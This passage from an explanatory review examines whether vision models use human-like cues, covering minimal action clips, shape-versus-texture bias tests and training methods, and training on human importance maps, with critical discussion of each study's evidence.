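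As in the BagNet-33 test, the human gap is based on shares of viewers and the model's on probabilities. To make them comparable, the researchers set a separate threshold for each verb. For example, people recognized the minimal clips of "put" 59% of the time, so the threshold for "put" was 0.15, the probability that the model exceeded on 59% of those clips. A model that gives the right verb a probability of 0.15 may well choose a different verb as its answer, so passing this threshold doesn't mean it recognized the action.

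The model's gap can also be small because its confidence was already low before the crop. For "serve", which occurs only among the Hard clips, the gap was 0.00 points with a standard deviation of 0.01, most likely because the model had almost no confidence in the correct verb before or after the crop. On the shuffled clips, the model gave the right verb for 48 out of 474, whereas people passed the recognition threshold on 129. The model's small gap is therefore not evidence that it copes well with missing information.

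Side4Video dates from 2023 and is only one design. Rahmaniboldaji and colleagues acknowledge that other kinds of model, including those that combine video with language, might behave differently.

### What disappears when recognition fails

The size of the gap is little help in identifying which cues people and the model use, so the researchers marked four things in every frame: the hand performing the action, the object it handles, all other objects, and the background. They then calculated how much of each was left after a crop.

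One clip labelled "put" shows the pattern they found. Side4Video named the action correctly from the whole clip. The researchers then compared two crops from the first round:

| Crop | Handled object left | Hand left | Other objects left | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower left | 96% | 88% | 4% | "close" |
| Upper right | 3% | 0.6% | 79% | "put" |

People recognized the action in the lower-left crop, which contains nearly everything a person would consider part of it, but the model got it wrong. The model correctly answered "put" for the upper-right crop, which shows almost none of the action, so it evidently did not need the object or the hand to be in view.

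That does not prove that Side4Video inferred the action from the surroundings, because "put" may be a common guess when a picture contains little useful information. The researchers deliberately included clips of other actions that MOFO had mislabelled as "take", "open" or "put", so networks do predict these verbs in error. To separate the two explanations, someone would need to check how often Side4Video predicts "put" for similar crops of other actions.

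In another "put" clip, the model's confidence rose from 39% on the minimal version to 56% on a sub-minimal one. The smaller crop had less than 2% of the handled object and about half of the hand visible in the larger crop, but it kept most of the surrounding objects. Rahmaniboldaji and colleagues first suggest that the crop made the action easier to see by removing distracting details, though their measurements suggest the opposite. They later cite the same clip as evidence that the model relies on context and fine texture.

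The averages support a less dramatic difference between people and the model. When people went from recognizing a clip to failing, the crop had removed 24% of the handled object's original area. The crop had removed 14.4% when the model went from right to wrong and 13.7% when the model stayed right, so losing the object hardly distinguished the model's failures from its successes. Other objects lost 9.7% of their area when the model failed and 5.9% when it recovered from an earlier mistake. The researchers conclude that people fail when the handled object disappears, while the model fails when the surrounding scene does.

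The human half of that conclusion needs the same check, since people might also lose much of the object and still succeed. Rybansky and colleagues compared minimal clips with unrecognizable crops from about the same round. In the Hard clips, the minimal versions contained 23% of the handled object and the unrecognizable ones 13%. In the Easy clips, the figures were 12% and 8%. Strong edges also helped to predict recognition, but the visible area of the hand did not add significantly to the prediction. Even with eleven such measurements, a statistical classifier correctly separated recognizable from unrecognizable crops only 60% to 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The handled object matters to people, but much of the difference between success and failure is still unexplained.

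People still use the surroundings when they can see them. In *Primed for Action* (2026), the same team showed 36 people a still frame of the whole scene for 0.4 seconds before a clip. Accuracy on minimal clips was 78% after this frame and 57% after a scrambled version of it. A crop that covers 3.6% of the frame can contain a cup or a tap but not the layout of a kitchen, so the search for minimal clips favours compact cues over ones that spread across the scene. The search identifies what is enough for people when they can see little else, which may differ from what they rely on in a whole video.

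Cropping also removes several things at once. A more direct test of reliance would erase only the surroundings in one version of the video and only the hand and object in another.

### Three ways to train on minimal clips

Rahmaniboldaji and colleagues suggest two ways to shift models towards human cues. One is to add a training task that directs a model to the handled object. Shiota (2024) provides some support for this kind of training in *Egocentric Action Recognition by Capturing Hand Object Contact and Object State*, which reports that teaching models about hand contact and the state of objects improved first-person action recognition, including in unfamiliar scenes. However, hand contact and object state are facts about the action, and a developer can label them without knowing which crops people recognize.

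The other suggestion is to train models to "maintain performance across MIRC and sub-MIRC transitions", that is, from minimal to sub-minimal clips. The researchers expect this to encourage models to use the same cues as people. But people fail on sub-minimal clips, often because the cue they relied on is gone. A model that succeeds on those clips has to rely on whatever information remains.

On the sub-minimal version of the second "put" clip, the model is 56% confident in the correct answer, which gives a loss of about 0.58. Raising its confidence to 90% would cut the loss to about 0.11, so training would strengthen the model's reliance on whichever cues produced that answer. That version shows less than 2% of the handled object, so those cues are unlikely to be the ones people use.

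The proposal combines aims that need different training targets:

| Aim | Wanted on a minimal clip | Wanted on a sub-minimal clip |
|---|---|---|
| Match human success | Correct answer | Anything |
| Match human failure too | Correct answer | Uncertainty |
| Exceed people | Correct answer | Correct answer |

Training a model to match human success means giving it minimal clips with their correct labels. These clips show little besides the handled object and its immediate surroundings, so the model has fewer irrelevant cues to learn from. It can still learn from some, such as a patch of worktop or the colour of the light.

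Ben-Yosef and colleagues had already tried a small version of this. They trained C3D on 25 clips similar to a minimal clip of rowing, along with 10,000 clips of other things. It became good at telling new examples of the two apart. Yet its gap between minimal and sub-minimal clips that differed in area or resolution was only 0.02, compared with 0.63 for people. VGG19, a network that analyses single frames, reached 0.34 after similar training. So learning to recognize the clips that people recognize did not make either network fail where people fail. Both networks are old and the test covered one action, so it shows only that this kind of training does not automatically make a network rely on the same cues as people.

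Training a model to fail where people fail would require penalizing confidence on sub-minimal clips. The clearest way is to use the human recognition rate as the target, so a clip that 30% of viewers recognize should get a confidence of about 0.3. This pushes the model to rely on whatever the last crop removed. But the model receives every crop at the same size, so smaller crops tend to look blurrier, and it could learn to lower its confidence on blurry images without learning anything about hands or objects.

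This target also has the clearest drawback, because it teaches a model to reject correct answers. Whether that is worthwhile depends on whether the rejected cue would still work in another kitchen, and we can't tell that from people failing on a clip.

Training a model to exceed people means rewarding correct answers on both kinds of clip, as training to maintain performance would. This may well make models more robust to cropping, as training on small crops did for Srivastava and colleagues' network. A developer with this aim needs little human data, since random crops with correct labels would serve the same purpose at almost no cost.

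The experiment used 4,360 people for 36 clips, or about 121 per clip. At that rate, finding minimal versions of all 67,179 clips in Side4Video's training set would take about eight million participants, so any practical method would have to predict people's limits from a small sample. Rahmaniboldaji and colleagues have not yet trained a model in either of the ways they suggest, so their study provides no evidence on whether human cues improve robustness or how much they reduce accuracy.

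### Separate networks for body and background

Aglinskas and Anzellotti (2025), in *Improving action classification with brain-inspired deep networks*, did run a training experiment, and they separated the action from its surroundings more cleanly than a crop can. They used videos of people performing 121 kinds of action. They had a program outline the person in every frame and made two altered versions of each video. One showed the body on a black background, and the other showed only the background, with the area where the person had moved filled in to leave no silhouette.

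They started from a difference between brains and ordinary video networks. The human brain has some areas that respond mainly to bodies and others mainly to scenes, whereas a standard network processes the whole frame together. If a basketball court is enough to identify basketball, training does little to teach the network how a player moves.

The researchers therefore built a model from two networks of the same design. One received only bodies and the other only backgrounds, and the model added their scores to reach a joint answer. They trained it on the sum of three losses:

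total loss = loss of the body network + loss of the background network + loss of the joint answer

Suppose the background network gives "basketball" a probability of 95% because it recognizes the court, while the body network gives it only 5%. The joint answer may be correct, so its loss is low. But the body network's own loss is about 3.0 and falls only if that network learns something about the player, so a good background cue no longer stops the model from learning a second one.

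For comparison, the researchers trained a standard network on whole frames. They also tested 28 people on 50 of the actions, chosen because the standard network classified them best. People and models had to pick from the same five possible answers, so guessing would give 20%:

| | Whole video | Body only | Background only |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 94% | 76% |
| Standard network | 52.5% | 20% | 40% |
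| Body-and-background model | 66.25% | 62.5% | 42.5% |
| Body-and-background model with motion | 75% | 73.75% | 38.75% |

People's accuracy dropped very little when the background was removed, while the standard network's fell to chance. The two-part model relied on cues more like people did and was also 13.75 points more accurate on whole videos. Adding information about how each part of the picture moved raised its accuracy further.

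The 13.75-point gain on whole videos is uncertain because the test was apparently small. All the models' scores are multiples of 1.25%, which suggests a test of only 80 videos, so the gain would be 11 videos. The two-part model also did better on a harder test, in which the models had to choose among all 121 actions for each frame. It was right 16.2% of the time, compared with 5.2% for the standard network. Both scores are low, and a stronger standard network might have left much less room for improvement.

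It is also unclear which part of the method helped. The standard network never saw a body on a black background during training, so it may have failed on those videos partly because they looked unfamiliar. The two-part model was trained on such pictures, and in use it still depends on another program to separate the person from the scene. Aglinskas and Anzellotti rule out size as the explanation by showing that two networks without this separation, one for whole frames and one for motion, reached only 57.5%. A fairer control would be a single network trained on whole, body-only and background-only pictures. If it did as well as the two-part model, the varied training pictures would explain the improvement, and the resemblance to the brain would be incidental.

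They demonstrated robustness only to removing the background. They did not place people in misleading surroundings, such as a basketball player in a kitchen, where a model that adds both scores could still go wrong. They also did not test whether people could predict the model's remaining errors.

The training used no human responses, and none of the three losses penalized the model for succeeding where people fail. Without motion information, the model scored 42.5% on backgrounds alone, about the same as the standard network's 40%. It became more accurate by learning to use the body while still using the background.

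## Training models to prefer shape over texture

People recognize a cat mainly by its outline and the shapes of its parts, though its fur alone would often be enough to identify it. An influential 2018 experiment suggested that networks rely on such surface patterns, and researchers have since tried several ways of training them to use shape instead.

### The cue-conflict test

Many researchers had assumed that convolutional networks combine edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) suspected that texture mattered more. They showed silhouettes and edge drawings of objects to four networks and to human volunteers, and the networks did much worse than the people on both. But the networks had been trained on photographs, so they may have failed because such images were unfamiliar. Newer models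 still have trouble with silhouettes. The German news report *KI scheitert oft an simplen Silhouetten* (n-tv, 2026) describes a study in which more than 200 models showed this weakness.

To avoid unfamiliar drawings, the researchers made more natural pictures in which shape and texture contradicted each other. They used style transfer, which keeps the layout of one picture and gives it the surface of another. For example, it can combine a photograph of a cat with a close-up of elephant skin to produce a cat with elephant skin. They made 1,280 pictures this way from 160 objects and 48 textures, covering 16 categories. Ten people saw each picture for about a fifth of a second and then clicked on the icon for one of the categories. The networks classified the same pictures.

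The shape score is the share of shape answers among all answers that match either cue:

shape score = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Suppose a network is given 100 of these pictures, and its label matches the shape in 15, the texture in 45 and neither in 40. The shape score leaves out the 40 that match neither, so it is 15 / (15 + 45) = 0.25.

People scored 0.96. The networks scored between 0.17 and 0.43, with ResNet-50 at 0.22. In a separate experiment, the researchers told people to ignore the shape and name the texture, but they still often chose the shape.

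### Training on repainted photographs

Geirhos and colleagues suspected that the networks' preference for texture came from their training images. A version of BagNet that combines evidence only from 9-by-9-pixel patches had the right label in its top five for 70% of ImageNet photographs. If such small patches are enough, a network can do well in training without learning whole shapes.

They therefore repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. One cat might have the brushwork of a landscape and another that of a portrait, so texture no longer predicted the label, but the outline mostly survived. The same small-patch BagNet, when trained on these pictures, reached a top-five accuracy of only 10% on them, compared with 79% for ResNet-50. This confirms that repainting removed most of the useful information from small patches.

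Training on repainted pictures raised ResNet-50's shape score from 0.22 to 0.81. The researchers also trained it on a mixture of repainted and original photographs, then gave that network further training on the originals alone. They measured accuracy on ordinary photographs and an error index averaged over 15 kinds of image corruption:

| Training pictures | Accuracy on ordinary photographs | Corruption error (lower is better) |
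|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 76.1% | 76.7 |
| Repainted only | 60.2% | 77.3 |
| Both | 74.6% | 69.3 |
| Both, then originals again | 76.7% | 73.8 |

Training only on repainted pictures lowered accuracy on clean pictures by 16 percentage points and did not reduce the average corruption error. The network was more accurate than the original on noisy pictures, but much less accurate on pictures with defocus blur or altered brightness. Its accuracy fell less under corruption than the original network's did because it was lower on clean pictures to begin with.

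The mixture worked better, reducing the corruption error by 7.4 points while lowering accuracy by only 1.5 points. Further training on original photographs recovered the lost accuracy but reversed more than half of the improvement on corruptions. The resulting network was also better at locating objects in a scene, scoring 75.1 on a standard test compared with 70.7 for ordinary training.

### Whether shape preference caused the robustness

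Geirhos and colleagues attributed the robustness to a preference for shape, because rain, snow and noise disturb surfaces more than outlines. But repainting also exposes a network to a much greater variety of surfaces. This is a form of data augmentation, which means training a network on altered pictures so that it learns to ignore the alterations. Data augmentation can make a network robust whether or not it learns to prefer shape.

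The 2018 results cannot separate these explanations. The network with the reported shape score of 0.81 had no advantage in corruption error, and the researchers gave no shape scores for the two networks that did improve, so the experiment doesn't show whether robustness increased with shape preference.

Mummadi and colleagues (2021) separated the effect of shape preference from that of data augmentation. Burgert and colleagues cite this work as evidence that repainting may improve robustness independently of shape preference. They add that neither shape nor texture preference reliably predicts how well a model generalizes. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) examined that relationship in a large comparison. A developer who wants a robust network therefore can't rely on the shape score instead of testing robustness directly.

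### Problems with the score

The score has problems even as a measure of preference. Burgert and colleagues point out that the texture in a cue-conflict picture often includes colours and pieces of outline. The texture also fills the background, so a network that uses the whole picture receives more texture than shape. The icons people clicked on showed object outlines, which may have encouraged them to answer by shape.

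Many of the pictures are also hard to recognize. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 88 people to identify the shape in some cue-conflict pictures and the texture in others. Agreement was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

This changes the meaning of the human score of 0.96. People may often have chosen the shape because they could not identify the texture. This could also explain why some kept choosing the shape after the researchers told them to name the texture. People had recognized nearly all the original texture photographs, so the difficulty probably arose when style transfer put those textures onto other objects.

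Convolutional networks also had trouble naming either the shape or the texture. When Kim and colleagues let them choose among all the labels they had learned, they named the shape in an average of 4% of pictures and the texture in 21%. Limiting the choice to a few categories, as the original test does, raised the figures to 20% and 30%. Those averages imply a shape score of 0.16 with all labels and 0.40 with the shorter list, so much of the apparent preference can depend on which answers are available.

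A ratio also doesn't show how well a model uses either cue. A model that recognizes 8% of shapes and 2% of textures scores 0.8, and so does one that recognizes 80% and 20%. Training can therefore raise the score just by making a model worse at recognizing textures.

Results from *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* illustrate how similar shape scores can hide large differences in accuracy. The cue-conflict pictures were made from computer models of objects, and in one condition they showed only an object's outer contour, filled with a texture. Five leading networks identified the shape in 35% of these pictures and the texture in 27%. People, who were told which cue to name, identified 87% of shapes and 56% of textures. These figures give shape scores of 0.56 for the networks and 0.61 for people, although people were far better at identifying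 both cues. The tasks differed, so the scores are not strictly comparable.

Kim and colleagues built a replacement test that scores shape and texture separately. It uses ten categories that people recognize mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten mainly by texture, such as strawberries. A model ranks all its labels for each picture and earns 1 point if the correct label comes first, a half if second, a third if third, and so on. Human agreement on the new pictures was 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture. Convolutional networks identified 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures, so the new test has far more recognizable pictures than the old one. But the shapes and textures belong to different categories, so a difference between the two scores may partly reflect how hard those categories are to recognize.

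### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues measured reliance instead of preference by weakening one cue at a time in 800 ordinary photographs from 16 categories. They disrupted overall shape by cutting each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the pieces. A 6 by 6 grid also broke up local shape (the contours of individual parts). They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges. Twenty people classified the pictures by clicking on written category names instead of icons.

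An ordinary ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy when texture was weak and 83% when the large pieces were shuffled, but only 28% when the small pieces were shuffled. The researchers concluded that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, not texture. With the small pieces shuffled, people kept 76% of their accuracy, a ResNet-50 with a modern training procedure kept 62%, and ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network, kept 65%. Better general training therefore removed much of the difference between people and the ordinary ResNet-50, without any attempt to imitate human vision.

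The comparison between shape and texture depends on how much of each cue the researchers removed. They found that shuffling small pieces of an image left about 18% of the shape information they tracked, while a nearly identical smoothing filter left 52% of the texture. A larger loss of accuracy after shuffling could mean that the network relied more on shape, or just that shuffling removed more of the shape than smoothing removed of the texture.

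Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to equalize the damage. They described each picture with a fixed set of simple measurements of its patterns. They then calculated how far apart the categories lay relative to the spread within each category, and compared this separation before and after altering the pictures:

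damage index = 1 − separation after the change / separation before it

If the separation falls from 2 to 1.5, for example, the index is 0.25. The researchers blurred the pictures to weaken texture and warped them like a rubber sheet to weaken shape. At similar index values, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blurring than from warping. Jiang and colleagues concluded that these networks rely more on texture than on shape, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues had found.

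Jiang and colleagues' calibration addresses a real problem but does not settle the question. Blur removes fine contours as well as texture, so some of the loss may come from local shape. They also replaced both of the earlier alterations, so the reversal may not be due to calibration alone. Their index measures damage to the measurements they chose, which may differ from damage to the information that a network or a person uses.

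The two studies agree more about newer designs. Jiang and colleagues found that vision transformers generally kept more accuracy than convolutional networks under blur and distortion. A vision transformer divides a picture into patches and can combine information from distant patches at every stage. Burgert and colleagues found that transformers and other modern designs can depend much less on local shape, although some newer convolutional networks still depended on it.

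### Training with a child's developing sight

A newer approach gradually changes the training pictures to mimic how a child's sight develops. Newborns see little colour, fine detail or faint contrast. Children born with cataracts can have lasting difficulty recognizing how parts fit together, even after surgery, perhaps because they missed some of this early visual experience. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) tested whether networks also benefit from starting with poor sight.

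They collected measurements of human vision from birth to age 25 and used them to alter each training picture in three ways according to the network's simulated age. The first was blur. For a picture 100 pixels wide, the blur has a standard deviation of 4 pixels at a visual acuity of 20/600, which is very poor sight, and 0.13 pixels at 20/20, which is normal for adults.

The second change reduced colour by mixing each picture with its grey version:

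picture at a given age = (1 − colour sensitivity) × grey version + colour sensitivity × colour version

Colour sensitivity is 0 at birth and 1 in an adult. At a sensitivity of 0.25, the picture is three parts grey and one part colour.

The third change removed faint contrast. Any picture can be split into wave patterns, from broad patches of light and dark to fine detail. The program deleted every pattern whose power was below a threshold, and it lowered the threshold as the simulated child grew. In two of the three main versions of the method, the threshold at birth was one ten-thousandth of the power of the strongest pattern. This would keep most of the boundary of a dark cup against a white wall but remove the faint grain of the cup's glaze.

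Each network went through the training pictures 300 times. In the version that favoured shape most, each pass represented one month of development, so sight kept improving until the end of training. A balanced version advanced two months per pass and a version that favoured accuracy advanced four, so these networks reached adult sight earlier. The versions also differed in how they set the contrast threshold. All the networks took their tests on clear pictures. These are the results for ResNet-50 on a collection of 1.5 million photographs:

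| Training | Shape score | Accuracy on ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.34 | 63.0% |
| Developmental, favouring accuracy | 0.70 | 65.0% |
| Developmental, balanced | 0.83 | 58.7% |
| Developmental, favouring shape | 0.90 | – |

The version that favoured accuracy doubled its shape score and gained two points of accuracy, which is evidence against the view that human-like cues must make a model less accurate. But the balanced version lost 4.3 points, and Lu and colleagues describe a general trade-off between shape preference and accuracy. Even the balanced version received clear pictures later in training and in the test, so its loss came from what it had learned, not from any lasting limit on its input.

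The researchers chose these versions after trying 48 combinations of settings on a smaller collection, where they could see both the shape scores and the accuracies. They then used the same settings on larger collections, which makes it less likely that the results depend on lucky tuning. The balanced version also raised the shape scores of eight other networks, including two vision transformers. However, all these scores come from the cue-conflict test, which has the problems already described.

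Lu and colleagues trained networks with every combination of the three changes (blur, colour and contrast) to find out which mattered. Contrast alone raised the shape score from 0.34 to 0.73, and all three together raised it to 0.85. Blur alone produced 0.41, and blur with colour 0.44. Earlier attempts to imitate children's sight had mostly used blur, which may explain why they achieved less. Lu and colleagues tested only one network per combination, so small differences may be due to chance.

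They also presented the simulated ages in random order. After the first 20 simulated months, the networks that followed the natural order had consistently higher shape scores. The shape preference therefore depended on the order of the pictures as well as their degradation.

### Robustness after developmental training

Lu and colleagues tested the balanced version on 16 kinds of image corruption. It was about twice as accurate as the standard network under severe noise, blur and bad weather, and three to four times as accurate under severe loss of image quality, such as heavy compression or missing pixels. As the researchers blurred the test pictures more, its accuracy declined at about the same rate as people's. That result is less surprising than the improvement on noise and weather, because the developmental training included blur but not noise or bad weather.

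The evidence on adversarial perturbations is weaker. Under the strongest perturbations tested in three common kinds of attack, the standard network was right 11% to 17% of the time and the balanced one 32% to 40%. But in two of the three, the attacker could change each pixel by at most 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about a quarter of one step in a digital picture with 256 brightness levels. Some of the networks that Lu and colleagues trained for comparison had learned to resist changes about 16 times larger. Developmental training made these small attacks less effective, but the results provide little evidence about stronger ones.

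The researchers also counted random noise as an attack, although it is not computed to make a particular model fail. Their network did better under such noise than networks with adversarial training, while adversarial training gave good protection against computed perturbations. Developmental training also needed less than a quarter of the computing time. It may therefore be an efficient defence against corruptions, but it does not replace adversarial training where someone may deliberately attack the model.

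Versions with higher shape scores were also more robust in most of the tests. Stronger developmental training could have produced both, so this does not show that shape preference caused the robustness. The training also exposed the networks to many degraded pictures, much as repainting exposed them to many surfaces. Lu and colleagues reported how random order affected shape preference but not how it affected robustness. Testing that effect on robustness would help show whether the same degraded pictures would make a network equally robust in any order.

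*Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025) gives some independent support for developmental training. Its networks learned without labels from videos of objects, with gradual changes in colour, gradual changes in sharpness, and scenes that changed smoothly over time. Each component improved robustness to corruptions, as did all three together. Lu and colleagues, by contrast, found that blur and colour alone did little against noise or bad weather. The two groups trained their networks differently, so it is unclear which parts of a child's visual experience are useful to models in general.

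### Local outline and the arrangement of parts

A network could get a high shape score without recognizing whole shapes. A cup's shape includes local outlines, such as the curve of its handle and the edge of its rim, and their arrangement, with the handle at the side and the rim at the top. A network could recognize the handle's curve without using the handle's position.

Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) found early evidence of this difference. When they disrupted the overall shape of objects but preserved local features, human accuracy fell to 28%, while convolutional networks gave the same labels as before. When they altered only the local contours, people had no difficulty but the networks failed. This fits the later finding that shuffling a picture's large pieces reduced ResNet-50's accuracy much less than shuffling small ones.

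*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test using pictures that differ only in how their pieces are arranged. An image generator made 16 square pieces that form a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. Both pictures contain the same textures and bits of outline, so a model that ignores arrangement can't tell them apart.

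A model gets a point only if it names both pictures in a pair correctly. With nine possible categories, guessing would get about 1.2% of pairs right (1/9 × 1/9). One advantage over the cue-conflict score is that a model cannot raise this score just by becoming worse at textures.

The researchers tested 86 models. BagNets, which ignore how patches are arranged, scored near chance. Training on repainted pictures and adversarial training both greatly increased the cue-conflict score but had little or no effect on the anagram score. These methods evidently changed which cue the networks followed when cues conflicted, without teaching them much about how parts fit together. Across all the models, differences in one score accounted for only about 41% of the variation in the other.

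Accuracy on ordinary photographs was also a poor guide to performance on the anagrams. A vision transformer trained on labelled ImageNet photographs classified 76% of them correctly but solved only 24% of the anagrams. SigLIP, a similar transformer trained to match pictures with text, classified 75% of the photographs correctly and solved 78% of the anagrams. The reported percentages are consistent with a test of only 72 pairs, so small differences between models mean little, but the gap between these two amounts to about 39 pairs. The best models approached human performance.

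Doshi and colleagues also studied how one successful model, DINOv2, solves the anagrams. DINOv2 is a transformer that learns from pictures without labels. When the researchers let each patch of the picture use information only from its close neighbours, the anagram score fell sharply, especially if they made the change in the middle layers. When each patch could use only distant patches, the score hardly changed. DINOv2 therefore relies on relations across the whole picture.

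The anagrams look like paintings in black on a grey background, which may favour models trained on many kinds of picture over those trained only on photographs. This could explain part of SigLIP's advantage. It is less likely to explain why repainted training pictures didn't help, since those networks were trained almost entirely on images with painted surfaces.

Lu and colleagues tested whether their networks could identify large shapes hidden in scenes, such as a cat formed by the trees of a forest. They did not use the anagram test. The standard ResNet-50 identified the hidden shape in 9% of pictures, a network trained on repainted photographs in 14%, and the developmental version that relied most on shape in 36%. That version identified the surrounding scene in 20% of pictures, compared with about 60% for other models. This suggests that developmental training improved recognition of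 overall shape more than training on repainted photographs did, although the network still missed most of the hidden shapes.

The same test included three general-purpose models that accept pictures and text. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best, with 21%, and GPT-4o scored 15%. Lu and colleagues write that they explicitly asked these models to find the hidden shape, but the instructions in their methods section only ask for the most suitable ImageNet label. If a picture of a forest contains a hidden cat, a model could reasonably name something in the forest. The results therefore show which cue the models favoured under a vague instruction, but not whether they could see the hidden shape. These models are also much less capable than those available in late 2026.

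Of these methods, developmental training gives the best reason to imitate human vision, because it made models more robust to image corruptions and, in its mildest version, did not reduce accuracy. But the models that did best on the anagrams learned from pictures alone or from pictures paired with text, without imitating the limits of human vision. A developer who wants a model to recognize how parts fit together can therefore choose a training method that encourages it to combine information across the whole picture, without limiting its vision to match a child's.

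## Training models on maps of what people find important

Training on repainted or blurred pictures steers a network towards one kind of feature. Another approach steers it towards certain parts of each picture, by penalizing it during training when its map of which parts are important differs from people's.

### A game for collecting human maps

This approach needs human-made maps for a great many pictures. Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues collected them in 2017 with an online game called ClickMe (*Learning what and where to attend*, 2018). A player saw an ImageNet photograph with its label and painted over the parts most informative for recognizing the object. A neural network classified the object from only the painted areas, slightly enlarged. The round ended when the right label was among the network's five highest-scoring answers, or after seven seconds. Faster rounds earned more points,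 and top scorers won gift cards.

In under eight months, 1,235 players produced 472,946 maps of 196,499 photographs. They usually painted the faces of animals, even snakes, and the wheels, engines or cockpits of vehicles. When two players painted the same photograph, their maps had an average rank correlation of 0.58, where 1 means they ranked every part in the same order of importance. For maps of two different photographs, the correlation was still 0.18, probably because objects tend to be near the middle of a picture.

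The 200 most frequent players did no better in the second half of their rounds than in the first (53.6% success in both), so they apparently did not learn to paint whatever helped the network instead of what helps people. For ten photographs, the players' maps had a correlation of 0.59 with maps from an earlier game, Clicktionary, in which a second person did the guessing.

To check that the painted parts were enough for recognition, the researchers briefly showed 120 people partly hidden pictures and asked whether each contained an animal. Half saw the parts that ClickMe players had ranked highest, and they reached their best accuracy when 6% of the pixels were visible. The others saw the parts that attract attention when people look at a picture with no particular task, and they needed the whole picture. ClickMe maps, like minimal images, therefore show what is enough for people to recognize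 an object, but they don't show everything people rely on.

### The network's map and the training loss

A network's importance map can come from its gradient, the rate at which the score for a label changes as each pixel changes. If making a pixel brighter by 0.001 raises the score for "cup" by 0.002, the gradient at that pixel is 2. Training already uses the same kind of calculation to adjust the weights, so a program can compute both the map and the weight changes that would alter it.

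The gradient measures only the effect of very small changes to the image, so it can understate how much a network relies on a cue. A network might classify a cup with such high confidence that slightly darkening the handle hardly changes the score, even though erasing the handle would change it noticeably.

Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, built a training method around this map, which they call the neural harmonizer. Its loss has three terms:

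total loss = classification loss + λ₁ × difference between the maps + λ₂ × sum of the squared weights

The first term is the ordinary training loss, and the last is a common penalty on large weights, which discourages a network from memorizing its training pictures. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the other two terms count relative to classification.

To calculate the difference between the maps, the program makes several smaller, blurrier copies of both, so that they have to match in broad layout as well as in detail. It rescales each copy to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then replaces negative values with 0, which leaves only places of above-average importance. For each size, the program squares the differences between the two maps, adds them up and takes the square root. It then adds the results for all the sizes.

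Suppose a picture of a cup has only four parts and a single map size:

| Part | Human map | Human map after rescaling | Network's map | Network's map after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handle | 6 | 1.41 | 1 | 0 |
| Rim | 4 | 0.47 | 1 | 0 |
| Worktop | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0.47 |
| Tap | 1 | 0 | 6 | 1.41 |

The difference is √(1.41² + 0.47² + 0.47² + 1.41²), or about 2.11. If the network's values were 600, 400, 100 and 100, the difference would be zero, because rescaling removes the overall size of the gradient. The penalty therefore affects where a network is sensitive but does not directly limit how sensitive it is.

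Only about one in six ImageNet training pictures had a human map. For the rest, the researchers left out the map term.

### What happened to match and accuracy

Before training any networks this way, Fel and colleagues correlated the maps of 84 existing networks with human maps. They divided each correlation by 0.66, the agreement between two random halves of the players, so a score of 100% would mean that a network matched people as well as people matched each other.

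The best score was 38%, for a network called DenseNet121. More accurate networks matched the human maps less well. ConvNeXt, the most accurate at 85.8%, scored only 22%, about the same as a BagNet with an accuracy of 63%. Half of the 84 networks scored lower than a single map made by averaging all the human ones, which is brightest near the centre and is the same whatever the picture shows. Some of this mismatch may arise because gradients often vary sharply from pixel to pixel, while human maps are smooth.

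Fel and colleagues give two possible reasons for the decline. The newer networks may have surpassed people at this task and learned useful features that people do not use, or they may be exploiting shortcuts in ImageNet. The comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations, so a poor match with people is not in itself a fault.

The researchers then trained four networks with the map penalty. A vision transformer's match with people rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its accuracy on ordinary photographs improved by 4%. Two convolutional networks also improved on both measures, while a third, EfficientNetB0, matched people much better but gained almost no accuracy. On this evidence, a network can rely on the places people choose without becoming less accurate.

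However, the networks in these experiments were not the strongest available. *Adversarial Alignment* (Linsley, Feng and colleagues, 2023) lists an accuracy of 75.7% for the transformer trained with human maps, about ten points below ConvNeXt's. A network that has learned less from its training pictures has more to gain from extra information. Neither team applied the method to networks already trained on larger collections, so these results do not show how human maps would affect the best models.

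Linsley and colleagues also varied the strength of the penalty. For a small version of MaxViT, another transformer, raising it from 1 to 10 improved the match from 45.3% to 59.0% and lowered accuracy from 78.6% to 78.1%. For a small ConvNeXt, the same increase lowered accuracy by half a point and left the match at 73.2%. Over this range, a stronger penalty reduced accuracy only slightly but didn't always improve the match.

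Fel and colleagues tested whether the networks also used the important parts as people do. They had 199 people decide within 0.55 seconds whether partly hidden pictures contained an animal. The researchers revealed between 1% and 100% of the important parts of each picture, according to the Clicktionary maps, and measured how quickly accuracy rose as more became visible. The transformer trained with human maps followed the human accuracy curve more closely than the ordinary transformer did, although its training had not directly required this.

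That is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it may seem that the network uses the same features as people. The test uncovered each picture in stages, starting with the parts that people rank highest. A network trained to be sensitive to those parts would need less of the picture to answer correctly, whichever features it used within them.

### Where adversarial perturbations fall

Linsley and colleagues used the same human maps to study adversarial perturbations. They argue that a robust network should be hard to fool with small changes, and that any change that does fool it should fall on the parts of the image people use to recognize the object. People are more likely to notice, or be confused by, an attacker's changes to a monkey's face than changes to leaves in the background.

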